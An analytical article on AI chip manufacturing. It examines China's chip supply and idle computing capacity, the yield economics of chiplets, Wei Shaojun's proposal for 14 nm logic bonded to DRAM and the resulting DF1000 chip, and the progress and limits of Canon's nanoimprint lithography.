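Chinese state media present the country's chip industry as gaining strength on all fronts. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, cites Huawei's Ascend 960DT as an example of a growing capacity to innovate across the supply chain. The chip is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. The earlier date does suggest progress in design, but it is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can make. At the event where Huawei brought the date forward, it also admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

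DeepSeek's plans give an idea of the chip shortage. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a cluster of around a gigawatt with that processor. If each 950DT used as much power as a processor in the CloudMatrix, a gigawatt would run nearly 690,000 of them, more than twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the 950DT, which is a smaller chip, uses less power, the cluster would need even more of them.

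Yet much of China's computing capacity is idle. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many data centres were running at 20 to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build many of the sites after ChatGPT appeared. Some are too far from users to respond quickly, and others have older chips or a mixture of brands that is hard to use together on one large job.

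Software makes the problem worse. Developers program Huawei's chips with CANN, which is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Software matters on Nvidia's hardware too, where changing only the program that served a model raised one rack's output almost fivefold.

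Chips can be in short supply even while many sit idle, because a buyer who wants to train a large model needs thousands of similar processors in one place, with working software. Scattered older chips can't easily take their place, but they could still do smaller jobs. If a data centre raised the use of its chips from 25% to 50%, it would double its output without new chips. It would need more electricity, but less than twice as much, because idle servers and cooling equipment already draw some power.

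## Chiplets: building a large chip from small dies, and the proposal to stack 14 nm logic on memory

Huawei's Ascend 910C processor joins two dies, or chiplets, in one package, and other companies now join a dozen or more. The method helps a factory whose wafers have many defects, because a small die is less likely to contain one. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to go further and bond 14 nm logic directly onto memory. He said in November 2025 that such chips could perform about as well as Nvidia's 4 nm ones.

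### Why small dies suit an imperfect factory

A speck of dust or a broken wire usually ruins only the die it is on. If such defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where A is the area of a die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A lithography machine can expose at most 33 by 26 mm at once, or 858 mm², so *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chiplets, takes an 800 mm² chip as its example. The table compares one die of that size with four dies of 2 cm² each. The last two columns give the silicon a factory has to process for every 8 cm² that works.

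| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Yield of a 2 cm² die | Silicon needed, large die | Silicon needed, small dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 82% | 18 cm² | 9.8 cm² |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 437 cm² | 22 cm² |

Small dies cut the silicon needed by a factor of 1.8 in the good factory and 20 in the poor one. The poor factory needs 2.2 times as much silicon as the good one when both use small dies, compared with about 25 times as much when both use large dies.

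Another cost model, *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), assumes 0.13 defects per square centimetre at 7 nm and 0.12 at 12 nm for products early in their life. China's SMIC may have a similar defect density. If 40% of the 665 mm² dies it made for Huawei worked, as the Financial Times reported, the formula gives about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that density, about 58% of the 400 mm² dies for the newer Ascend 950 should work. For a new chipmaker, 0.5 defects per square centimetre would be a more realistic assumption.

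The formula is too hard on large dies, however. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies collect several and others none. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore uses a negative binomial distribution, which gives

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 3, the 8 cm² die in the poor factory yields 8% instead of 1.8%, and the benefit of small dies falls from a factor of 20 to about 5. Designers of large GPUs also include spare cores and switch off the broken ones, which rescues many dies. Chiplets still help the poor factory most, but by less than the simple formula suggests.

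### Testing and packaging losses

Splitting a large die into four helps only because manufacturers can test the small dies and discard the bad ones before assembly. The split doesn't remove any defects, so without testing, the chance that four small dies picked at random all work is 0.82⁴, or 45%, the same as the yield of the large die.

Tests make mistakes too. If a test gives the right answer with probability T, the share of dies that pass is

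Y·T + (1 − Y)·(1 − T)

and the second term consists of broken dies. Suppose T is 99%. In the good factory, 99.8% of the 2 cm² dies that pass really work, and fewer than one four-die package in 100 contains a broken die. In the poor factory the share is 98.3%, and about one package in 15 fails. A poor factory therefore needs better testing as well.

Assembly causes further losses. If attaching each die succeeds 99% of the time, a four-die package will work 96% of the time and a 60-die package 55% of the time. Each failure wastes all the good dies already in the package. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) estimates that packaging a 60-chiplet accelerator costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single large die when 99% of bonds work, and 1.28 times as much when nearly all do. In that study, the savings on silicon outweighed the extra packaging cost.

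*Chiplet Actuary* finds that advanced packaging pays for itself only on advanced processes. Chiplets can save up to half the cost of the dies, but at 7 nm, packaging with a large silicon interposer (a slab of wiring under the dies) can cost about as much as the chips themselves. The case for chiplets is strongest when a factory is struggling with a difficult process, because they reduce the losses from defects. At 5 nm, defects account for more than half the cost of manufacturing an 800 mm² chip. A well-run 14 nm line has cheaper wafers and less waste to save, so the case for using chiplets there is weak.

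Chiplets don't reduce the total silicon area either, and the links between dies add to it. AMD built its first Epyc server processor from four dies with a combined area of 852 mm², and estimated that a single die would have needed 777 mm² but cost about 1.7 times as much. Using an older process adds far more area. Based on the transistor sizes in *Defying Moore*, 8 cm² of 3 nm logic would take about 57 cm² at 12 nm, or 29 dies of 2 cm². A fault that affects a whole wafer, such as poor overlay, ruins small dies as well as large ones.

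### The energy cost of leaving a die

Inside a die, a signal travels along a thin wire with a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. Charging a millimetre of it to 0.75 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules. Random data charges the wire for only about one bit in four, but the circuits that boost the signal along the way also use energy, so a reasonable estimate is 0.05 to 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre. Between dies, the signal passes through larger contacts and longer wires, and over a circuit board it needs powerful drivers to be readable when it arrives.

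A terabyte per second is 8 trillion bits per second, so every picojoule per bit adds 8 watts. The table gives typical energy use for recent designs, though individual links can differ from these values by a factor of two.

| Path | Picojoules per bit | Watts for 1 TB/s | Share of a 1,000-watt chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical hybrid bond | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| Neighbouring die, through silicon | 0.25–0.5 | 2–4 | 0.2–0.4% |
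| 10 mm of wire on the same die | 0.5–1 | 4–8 | 0.4–0.8% |
| Neighbouring die, through an ordinary package | 1–2 | 8–16 | 0.8–1.6% |
| HBM | 4 | 32 | 3% |
| Electrical link over a board or cable | 5 | 40 | 4% |
| Plug-in optical transceivers | 14 | 115 | 12% |

The value for vertical bonds is the 0.05 picojoules per bit that Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives for AMD's V-Cache, a memory die bonded onto a processor. This covers only the energy to cross the bond, not the energy to move data along ordinary wires to reach it. The value for optics uses the 11.5 watts per transceiver that Huawei's figures imply. Optics built into the same package as the chip can use perhaps a third as much.

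Sending data to a neighbouring die through silicon thus takes no more energy than sending it across a large die. Nvidia's Blackwell moves up to 10 terabytes per second between its two dies. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, that takes 40 watts, or 4% of the chip's power. Outside the package, the same traffic would take 400 watts over a circuit board, and through plug-in optics it would take more power than the whole chip uses. Splitting a chip into dies placed close together in one package therefore adds a few percent to the efficiency penalty.

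### AMD's MI300 and the mixing of process nodes

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, launched the MI300X at the end of 2023. It has eight compute dies of about 115 mm² each, which TSMC makes at 5 nm. The compute dies sit in pairs on four larger base dies of about 370 mm² each, made at 6 nm, a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process. The base dies hold a 256 MB cache and the circuits that connect to memory and to other chips. Eight stacks of HBM sit beside the base dies, and a silicon interposer underneath connects everything.

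AMD put only the arithmetic on the newer process because the other parts gain little from it. The cells that store bits in a cache have hardly shrunk in recent generations, and the circuits that drive a signal off the chip have to be large whatever the process. More than 60% of the MI300X's logic silicon is 6 nm, which leaves more of the scarce 5 nm wafers for other chips. Making such parts is probably a better use for 7 nm production lines than making whole AI processors, since the multiplications still run on the more efficient transistors.

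At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 89% of the compute dies and 69% of the base dies would work. Each compute die has 40 cores, of which AMD uses 38, so a die with defects in one or two cores can still be used. A single die with all the 5 nm silicon would cover about 920 mm², which is more than a lithography machine can expose at once.

The design doesn't seem to waste much electricity. The MI300X has a peak 16-bit speed of 1,307 teraflops and a rated power of 750 watts, which comes to 0.57 picojoules per operation. The same calculation gives 0.71 for Nvidia's H100, although rated figures understate the energy per operation of a chip that seldom reaches its peak speed.

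AMD has since reduced the number of dies. It lists two 6 nm base dies for its MI350X, down from four, with 3 nm compute dies on top and 288 GB of HBM. Data therefore crosses fewer boundaries between dies, and AMD can run the connections at a lower voltage. With a factory as good as TSMC's, the smallest possible dies aren't the best choice.

### Wei Shaojun's claims

In a widely noticed speech at a summit of chip executives on 25 November 2025, Wei proposed building chips from Chinese 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM (ordinary computer memory), joined face to face by hybrid bonding, according to Geopolitechs' English translation, *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM*. Software would reconfigure the circuits for each task so that fewer of them sat idle. He said a computing centre performing 10²¹ operations per second could use 85% less energy than one built from "traditional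 architectures", at 57% of the cost.

Wei also gave a speed of 120 teraflops and an efficiency of 2 teraflops per watt, which would mean a power draw of 60 watts. He didn't specify the number format, which is needed to judge the claim. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2 teraflops per watt would be better than the H100's 1.41 and close to the B200's 2.25. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would be worse than the H100's 2.8. Tom's Hardware compared his figure with the B200's 8.33 teraflops per watt at 4 bits, which is unfair to Wei if he meant a longer format.

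For 16-bit numbers, 2 teraflops per watt is ambitious but not absurd. It equals 0.5 picojoules per operation, and the simulated 12 nm accelerator in *Defying Moore* needed about 0.6 at its peak. The 85% saving is harder to believe. At 2 teraflops per watt, 10²¹ operations per second would take 500 megawatts. That would be an 85% saving only if the traditional centre drew 3.3 gigawatts, achieving 0.3 teraflops per watt, less than half of what the A100 achieved in 2020. Compared with H100s, which would need about 710 megawatts for the arithmetic, the saving would be 30%.

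Wei reportedly claimed to have surpassed Nvidia's older A100, but TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) gives the A100's official speed as 312 teraflops, well above the 120 of Wei's chip. So his chip could surpass the A100 only on efficiency.

In 2025, outside assessments of the proposal came from journalists who had no hardware or benchmarks. Tom's Hardware called it strictly hypothetical, but it has since become a product.

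### The DF1000

Wei is chairman and chief executive of Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company founded in 2024 to commercialize research from Tsinghua, according to 网易's *魏少军下场造芯！14nm超越4nm，东方算芯凭什么？* (2026). The company presented its first chip, the DF1000, on 13 July 2026. According to TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026), the company said the chip was ready for mass production and would ship by the end of the year.

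The DF1000 does 520 teraflops in BF16, a 16-bit number format, or 53% of an H100's speed. Its memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second is nearly twice the H100's and a third higher than the H200's. It can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. This balance suits generating answers better than training models.

The company's slogan at a Shanghai exhibition was "14 nm process, 4 nm performance", according to 红星资本局's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). The slogan is true of the DF1000's bandwidth but not of its arithmetic speed, even compared with an Nvidia chip from 2022. The DF1000 has about an eighth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin. The company also sells a liquid-cooled system of 64 chips with a speed of 33 petaflops, according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's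 72-chip GB200 rack.

A second chip, the DF2000, was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. ITBear's *东方算芯DF2000* (2026) lists it at 1,000 teraflops and 15 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, still at 14 nm. Sixty-four of them would have 1.7 times the GB200 rack's memory bandwidth and about 36% of its arithmetic speed. ITBear puts the arithmetic speed at only 18% of the rack's, because its figure for Nvidia's rack includes multiplications by zero that are skipped.

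TrendForce's account of the launch doesn't give power use, and ITBear listed it among the open questions about the DF2000. At Wei's 2 teraflops per watt, the DF1000 would draw 260 watts. If it were only as efficient as Nvidia's 12 nm V100, which did 125 teraflops on 300 watts, it would draw about 1,250 watts. The actual figure is probably somewhere between, so the chip could be anything from very good to rather poor.

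### How much energy stacking can save

Memory traffic uses less energy in a stack because the paths are short and numerous. One stack of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data connections that each carry 8 gigabits per second, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, while a memory module on a circuit board has 64. Hybrid bonding allows many more connections. Engineers polish two wafers extremely flat, with copper pads set into glass-like insulation, and press them together so that the insulation sticks. Heating then expands the copper until the pads fuse. Pads 10 micrometres apart allow 10,000 connections per square millimetre, and pads 1 micrometre apart allow a million. With that many connections, each one can run slowly, which removes the need for drivers that use a lot of power.

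The saving applies only to the memory traffic. Let m be the share of the newer system's energy that goes to memory traffic, f the fraction of that energy that remains after stacking, and k the penalty of the older logic. The stacked system then uses

m·f + (1 − m)·k

times as much energy as the newer one. By the power estimates in *Defying Moore*, k is about 3 for 16 nm logic compared with 5 nm logic, and 14 nm should be close to that. For f, engineers at the Chinese memory company UniIC reported 0.88 picojoules per bit in 2020 for the interface between bonded logic and memory. This is about a fifth of the 4 picojoules for HBM, though the two figures may not count quite the same circuits.

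If m is 40%, the result is 0.08 + 1.8, or about 1.9, so the stacked 14 nm chip would still use nearly twice as much energy as a conventional 4 nm one. Without stacking it would use 2.2 times as much, so the benefit is modest. The stacked chip would break even if memory traffic made up 71% of the 4 nm chip's energy.

A stacked 14 nm chip seems unlikely to match Nvidia's efficiency for most work. An H200 uses about 150 watts, or 22% of its rated power, to read memory at its full 4.8 terabytes per second. The share is higher when the arithmetic units are mostly idle, for example when a model serves only a few users, and a stacked chip might come close to Nvidia's efficiency there. Wei's reconfigurable circuits could also reduce waste, but they would do the same on a 4 nm chip.

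An operator with enough spare electricity to add 20% to its computing with 4 nm chips could add about 11% with chips that use 1.9 times as much electricity for the same computing.

### Heat, alignment and the yield of the stack

DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away faster when the chip is hot. Above 85 °C, standard DRAM has to refresh its contents twice as often, which takes time and energy. In a stack, the memory touches a processor that may give off hundreds of watts. Running the processor more slowly reduces the heat, but then the same work requires more chips. The problem is milder for AMD's MI300X because its hot compute dies are on top, next to the cooler, and its cache isn't DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* calls heat and bonding precision major concerns for Wei's design.

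The pads on the two wafers also have to line up. The DF1000's connections are less than a micrometre apart, according to Mujtaba's *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026), so two 300 mm wafers can be misaligned by only 0.1 or 0.2 micrometres at any point. VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2025 Technical Tip Sheet Simplified Chinese* (2025) reports that the research centre imec has shown bonds 250 nm apart. Bonding at the DF1000's spacing is demanding, but it tolerates errors dozens of times larger than leading-edge lithography, which must be accurate to a few nanometres.

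Yield may be the most awkward obstacle. Dongfang Suanxin bonds whole wafers before cutting them up, so it can't pick out good dies first, and a working processor may end up attached to broken memory. Suppose 70% of the logic dies work, 90% of the dies in each of two memory layers work, and 95% of the dies survive each of two bonding steps. Then only 51% of the stacks work (0.7 × 0.9² × 0.95²). Spare memory rows can repair some faults, but bonding whole wafers still gives up much of the advantage that chiplets offer a factory with low yields. Attaching tested dies one by one keeps that advantage, but it is slower and usually less precise. Wei acknowledged that stacking often lowers yields, and that China's limited access to advanced processes remains the ultimate ceiling on performance.

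Memory capacity could be a further limit. DRAM made at around 18 nm holds roughly 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, so a layer covering an 800 mm² processor would hold about 20 GB, a quarter of an H100's memory. A 16-bit model with 70 billion parameters would need seven such layers, spread over several chips unless the stack were very tall. Data moving between those chips would use board-level links, which take 100 times as much energy per bit as the vertical bonds.

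The proposal could still work, since Chinese companies have already sold logic with DRAM stacked on it. TechInsights' *SunLune Technology P3J706-01 (Jasminer X4 ASIC) Stacked Embedded DRAM (SeDRAM)* analyses a UniIC memory die from one such product, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip. An AI processor is harder to make this way because it is larger and hotter.

### Packaging as the new bottleneck

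A country that can make 14 nm or 7 nm dies at mediocre yields can use chiplets to get many more large processors from its factories. But it also needs interposers, precise bonding machines and a lot of testing. Packaging capacity was already scarce in 2025. Packaging tools are easier to copy than an EUV machine, but a company still has to build the factories and learn to run them well.

China's largest chip equipment makers are buying their way into hybrid bonding, according to *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026). The Dutch companies Besi and ASML are also pursuing the technology. Even established manufacturers find it hard. SK Hynix is keeping its existing bonding method for the memory in Nvidia's Rubin generation and plans to use hybrid bonding for HBM5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

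If stacked DRAM removes the need for HBM, it could ease the HBM shortage, which is now Huawei's tightest constraint. The DF1000 uses no HBM, and Dongfang Suanxin's suppliers are all Chinese. For China, easing the shortage may matter more than saving energy. It has plenty of electricity and few chips, so it could accept a twofold energy penalty for processors that don't need scarce HBM.

Companies with newer logic can use stacked memory too. eeNews Europe's *3D DRAM breakthrough promises major AI inference performance gains* reports that the American firm d-Matrix and its Taiwanese partner Alchip are developing an accelerator with 3D DRAM. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, plans to ship DRAM bonded directly to processors in 2027, according to Downing's *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (2026).

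If they succeed, the old process will use more energy relative to the new one. In the example above, the 14 nm system uses 2.2 times as much energy as the 4 nm system when both have HBM. If both have stacked memory, the 14 nm system uses 1.88 units of energy and the 4 nm system 0.68, a ratio of 2.8. Memory traffic takes the same energy in both systems, so when stacking reduces that energy, the difference between the transistors has a larger effect on the ratio.

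## Canon's nanoimprint lithography: stamping patterns in place of projecting them

Canon, the Japanese camera and printer maker, sells a machine that presses circuit patterns into liquid resist like a stamp. Researchers developed this method, nanoimprint lithography, in the mid-1990s, and Canon bought the American start-up Molecular Imprints in 2014 to turn it into a product. An imprinting machine can in principle print small transistors, whereas going back to a 7 nm or 14 nm process means accepting larger ones. Canon rates its machine for lines 14 nm wide, which it equates with a 5 nm process. If the machine achieved this in factory production, a chipmaker could make efficient chips without EUV light.

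### How the machine prints a layer

The machine works on one field at a time, a rectangle of 26 by 33 mm. According to *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025), an inkjet head first passes over the field and lays down droplets of thin resist, which takes about a third of a second. It puts more resist where the pattern has more to fill, because an even coat would leave some parts short and flood others.

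The machine then lowers the template, a transparent plate of fused silica with the pattern cut into its surface. Gas pressure behind the plate makes its middle bulge by about 10 micrometres, so the middle touches first and pushes excess resist outwards as the rest flattens. The resist flows into the grooves by capillary action, the effect that draws water up a thin tube. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a talk from Canon's American subsidiary, reports that the machine presses with less than a twentieth of atmospheric pressure.

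While the resist is still liquid, the machine lines the template up with the layer below. Microscopes look through the template at fine gratings on both surfaces. The overlapping gratings produce moiré fringes, broad stripes that move a long way when either grating shifts slightly, so the microscopes can detect errors of a nanometre. Sixteen small actuators around the template then shift or stretch it. To correct more complicated distortions, an array of tiny mirrors steers laser light to heat selected spots. The silicon wafer expands more than the fused silica template, so the heat changes the wafer's shape relative to the template.

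A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist. The machine lifts the template off in less than a tenth of a second and moves to the next field. Koch and Patel put the whole cycle at about 1.3 seconds. A wafer has roughly 100 fields, counting the partial ones at the edge, so imprinting takes 130 seconds, and loading and measuring add about 10%. One cell can therefore process 25 wafers an hour. Canon sells the machine as a cluster of four cells, which together process 100 wafers an hour. ASML advertises 220 for an EUV machine.

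### What disappears and what stays

An imprinting machine needs no tin plasma, drive laser, mirrors or vacuum. Koch and Patel estimate that a four-cell cluster costs about a tenth as much as an EUV machine, or about a quarter as much per wafer because it is slower. Their estimate excludes the cost of the templates. Imprinting also skips the usual baking and developing of the resist, but skipping the bake saves less than 1% of a wafer's processing time and cost.

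A fab that uses nanoimprint still has to do every later step, from etching to wiring. Pressing also leaves a thin film of resist at the bottom of each groove, which the fab has to etch through before it can etch the layer underneath. A company that bought Canon's machines would still need to develop a 5 nm process and learn to run it.

Koch and Patel call the machine a drop-in replacement for EUV, because the later steps depend only on the pattern in the resist. But Tom's Hardware's *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute* calls imprinting incompatible with production lines that use DUV or EUV, and concludes that chipmakers would have to design their processes around it. Canon's measurements support Koch and Patel, since the company has aligned imprinted layers with layers from a DUV machine. Imprinting does affect chip design, though. According to its *Technology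 Topics*, the Japanese flash-memory maker Kioxia introduced two design rules for imprinting, one for alignment marks and one for how patterns cover uneven parts of the wafer.

### Making and copying templates

The optics in an ordinary lithography machine shrink the image, so the photomask can be four times as large as the printed pattern in each direction. A nanoimprint template has to be the same size as the pattern it prints. Koch and Patel put the smallest features on advanced photomasks at around 40 nm, while a template for the same layers would need features closer to 20 nm. The template has a sixteenth of the photomask's area, so it takes less time to write, but it requires the best mask writers available.

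These machines draw with electron beams and take at least eight hours to write a modern mask. That would be far too slow for a part that wears out quickly, so the template maker writes one master and copies it by imprinting. It presses the master into resist on a blank quartz plate, then etches the pattern into the quartz. This plate becomes a submaster, from which the maker produces working templates in the same way.

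Canon's FPA-1100NR2, which copies templates, has a target speed of four an hour, and Resnick describes the copies as cheap compared with a master. In one test, the features on three copies of one master were positioned to within about 1.2 nm, and the copies differed from one another by 0.4 nm or less. The slow, precise work of making a master is therefore needed only once for each layer of a design, and a template maker can then copy the master quickly.

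Checking the copies is harder. Resnick reports that electron-beam inspection can resolve the features but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. The most advanced repairs he cites, on a 32 nm pattern, date from 2008, and repair of finer patterns is largely untested.

### Specifications and measured performance

Canon's product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists a 14 nm line width and an overlay of 4 nm or better. Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, considers this line width comparable to what ASML's standard EUV machines print. The table compares Canon's figures with outside estimates and requirements.

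| | Canon | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 14 nm | About the same for standard EUV |
| Overlay, specified | 4 nm or better | About 1 nm needed, if Koch and Patel's "4x too large" refers to this figure |
| Overlay, measured | 2.2–2.4 nm on average | 2.1–2.8 nm allowed for fine DRAM |
| Wafers per hour | 100 for four cells | 220 for EUV |
| Random defects per cm² | 0.03 at worst | Lower levels needed for logic than for memory |
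| Template life | 80 lots, about 2,000 wafers | About 50 wafers in customers' trials |

Resnick's overlay figures are for layers imprinted on top of DUV layers, measured at 96 points in each field. Each figure is the average error plus three standard deviations, so a few points were worse. The largest error on the wafer he shows was 6.3 nm. He presented the figures in March 2026, but a date stamp on that wafer's data suggests that Canon measured it in December 2021. *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing*, published by Semiconductor Engineering before 2025, gives a similar 2.3 nm for the same kind of test.

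In *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces*, Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues (2024) put the allowance for critical layers in DRAM memory at 15 to 20% of the half-pitch. At a half-pitch of 14 nm, Canon's average result would meet the 20% limit but not the 15% limit.

Koch and Patel think the overlay problem is difficult but solvable. Canon's machine has one wafer stage and reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while they expose another, and they read about ten times as many marks. Canon might have to redesign the machine to catch up.

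### Why contact causes trouble

A template touches each wafer about 100 times, whereas an EUV mask never touches it. Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography* (2023) explains that a hard particle caught between template and wafer can spoil the chip and break the template's pattern. The damaged template then prints the same fault in every field until someone notices. Fine features can also snap off the template by themselves, which damages it and leaves a loose particle.

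Canon has spent years working on filters, smooth airflow and air curtains to keep dust away from the wafer. Its target is one added particle in 2,500 wafers, and Resnick says several machines now achieve it. If particles were the main cause of template wear, that rate would be consistent with his figure of 80 lots for a template's life, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Koch and Patel give a much lower template life of 50 wafers, based on customers who tried the machine. A photomask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers.

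The difference matters a great deal to a fab. The table is for one that processes 50,000 wafers a month and imprints 20 layers on each. The calculations are based on the assumptions that a copying machine makes four templates an hour, that inspecting a template takes two hours, and that all the machines run without a break.

| Template life | Templates used per month | Copying machines | Inspection machines |
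|---|---|---|---|
| 50 wafers | 20,000 | 7 | 55 |
| 2,000 wafers | 500 | 1 | 2 |

Copying the templates is manageable in both cases, but inspecting every copy is not. Koch and Patel estimate that if each template lasts 50 wafers, one modern fab would need about as many mask inspection machines as the world makes in a year to check them all. They expect fabs to inspect the master closely and only a sample of the copies, so some bad templates will get through.

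Canon and its customers may be applying different standards for when a template is worn out. Resnick lists the 80-lot life next to a change in defect density of 0.1, which presumably means that a template reaches the end of its life once it has gained 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A field covers 8.6 cm², so by then the template would print nearly one extra defect in every field. A large AI die fills almost the whole field, so one fatal defect on the template would ruin every die on the wafer, and the fab would have to retire the template much sooner.

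Random defects, mostly from grooves that fail to fill and resist features that collapse, add to the problem. Resnick reports a maximum of 0.03 defects per square centimetre in 32 measurements over five months, and says this is stable enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, a flash memory with many stacked layers. That figure is for a single imprinted layer. If 20 layers each had 0.03 and every defect were fatal, the total of 0.6 defects per square centimetre would leave fewer than 1% of 8 cm² dies working, and about 30% of 2 cm² dies. Actual yields should be higher, because 0.03 was the worst measurement and many defects do no harm. Even so, a good factory has a total of only about 0.1 defects per square centimetre across all its steps.

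Small dies would help with repeated faults even more than with ordinary defects. A fault that repeats in every field ruins a quarter of the dies when each field holds four, instead of all of them when each field holds one.

### Memory before logic

A memory chip has millions of nearly identical rows and columns, including spares. When a test finds a faulty row, the manufacturer programs the chip to use a spare instead. Most logic has no such substitute, because each circuit has its own function. Ifuku and colleagues, who work at Canon, acknowledge that logic often needs far fewer defects than memory for this reason. AI processors fall between the two because they have spare cores, but a fault in their shared wiring or control circuits can still make the whole chip unusable.

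Canon therefore aimed at flash memory first, and the work has taken much longer than planned. Takashima, Takabayashi and colleagues (2016) presented a machine with the same model name in *Nanoimprint system development and status for high-volume semiconductor manufacturing* and expected to introduce it later that year. They named NAND flash as the likely first use, with DRAM and logic to follow. Canon's *Nanoimprint opens a new door to the future of digital society* describes trials at the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia. Canon put the machine on general sale only in October 2023. Semiconductor Engineering reported test equipment at Kioxia and SK Hynix, and a plan to mass-produce 3D NAND using nanoimprint by 2025.

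In October 2025 Koch and Patel described Kioxia as still trying out the machine, along with Micron. They quote customers' presentations from the previous two years, including one customer's description of defects as "the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". Both companies would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV, so their complaints are more persuasive than a competitor's.

Micron's tests also show how an imperfect tool can affect a chip's design. According to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*, Micron engineer Tomohiro Iwaki reported in 2024 that imprinting could produce DRAM patterns with a 40 nm pitch, which is between what DUV and EUV can do. Imprinting already met the general overlay requirement, but in a few places metal filled unwanted gaps or a pattern burst open. Iwaki attributed these defects to misalignment and tight margins between layers, and proposed adding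 features to the layout to prevent them. Ifuku said at the same conference that most defects in Canon's own evaluation were already on the wafers when they arrived, so better cleaning could remove them.

虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备* (2026) cites the Chinese consultancy CCID as saying that Samsung used imprinting to mass-produce 176-layer flash in 2020. That claim is hard to accept without further evidence, because Semiconductor Engineering later found that imprinting had yet to enter semiconductor production lines, and the Chinese article itself describes Samsung's earlier work as internal validation.

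Canon's best-known customer for logic is the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium that the University of Texas at Austin supports. Canon (2024) announced that it would ship the institute a machine on 26 September for research and prototypes. Van Gerven (2024), in *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*, calls it the first official sale. Intel and Samsung back the institute, so they can study imprinting there without putting it in their own factories. However, the institute's work concentrates on advanced packaging, where patterns are much coarser than in a 5 nm transistor.

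Canon's other plans for 2026 and 2027 suggest some caution about imprinting. In September the Japanese business magazine FACTA called imprinting the test of Canon's growth in chip equipment (*絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン*, 2026). Two months later Canon announced its first new 193 nm DUV machine in 24 years (辛, *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*, 2026). Imprinting remains in the product range, but Canon no longer relies on it alone for fine patterns.

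A simpler use of the same technology may reach logic factories first. Canon (2026) plans to sell a machine in 2027 that flattens wafers. It prints droplets of liquid where the surface is low, presses a flat glass plate onto the whole wafer and hardens the liquid, which reduces unevenness to 5 nm or less. The plate has no pattern to break or align, and a speck on it leaves one mark per wafer instead of one per field. The machine could improve EUV and DUV lithography, which both need flat wafers, but it wouldn't replace either.

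### Dai Nippon Printing's 10 nm template

Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) has developed templates since 2003 and is trying to extend imprinting to the newest processes. In December 2025 it announced a template with lines 10 nm wide, which it considers fine enough for the 1.4 nm generation of logic (DNP, 2025).

An electron-beam writer can't easily draw such lines close together. DNP therefore has it draw a coarser pattern, deposits a film on the sides of each line and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines. Chipmakers use this technique, self-aligned double patterning, on wafers. DNP applies it to the template, so a chipmaker could print the finished pattern in one press. The technique produces regular parallel lines, which further patterning steps have to cut into circuits.

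It may also answer an objection from Canon's customers. According to Koch and Patel, Kioxia and Micron found the edges on electron-beam templates so rough that features below 20 nm would need double patterning anyway. Kioxia's own researchers are more optimistic and describe low-cost, single-step patterning with a 14 nm half-pitch. Work on such fine patterns continues. The contents list for the 2026 SPIE conference on new patterning methods includes a paper on integrating imprinted patterns with half-pitches below 20 nm (Ruiz and Farrell, 2026, in *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026*).

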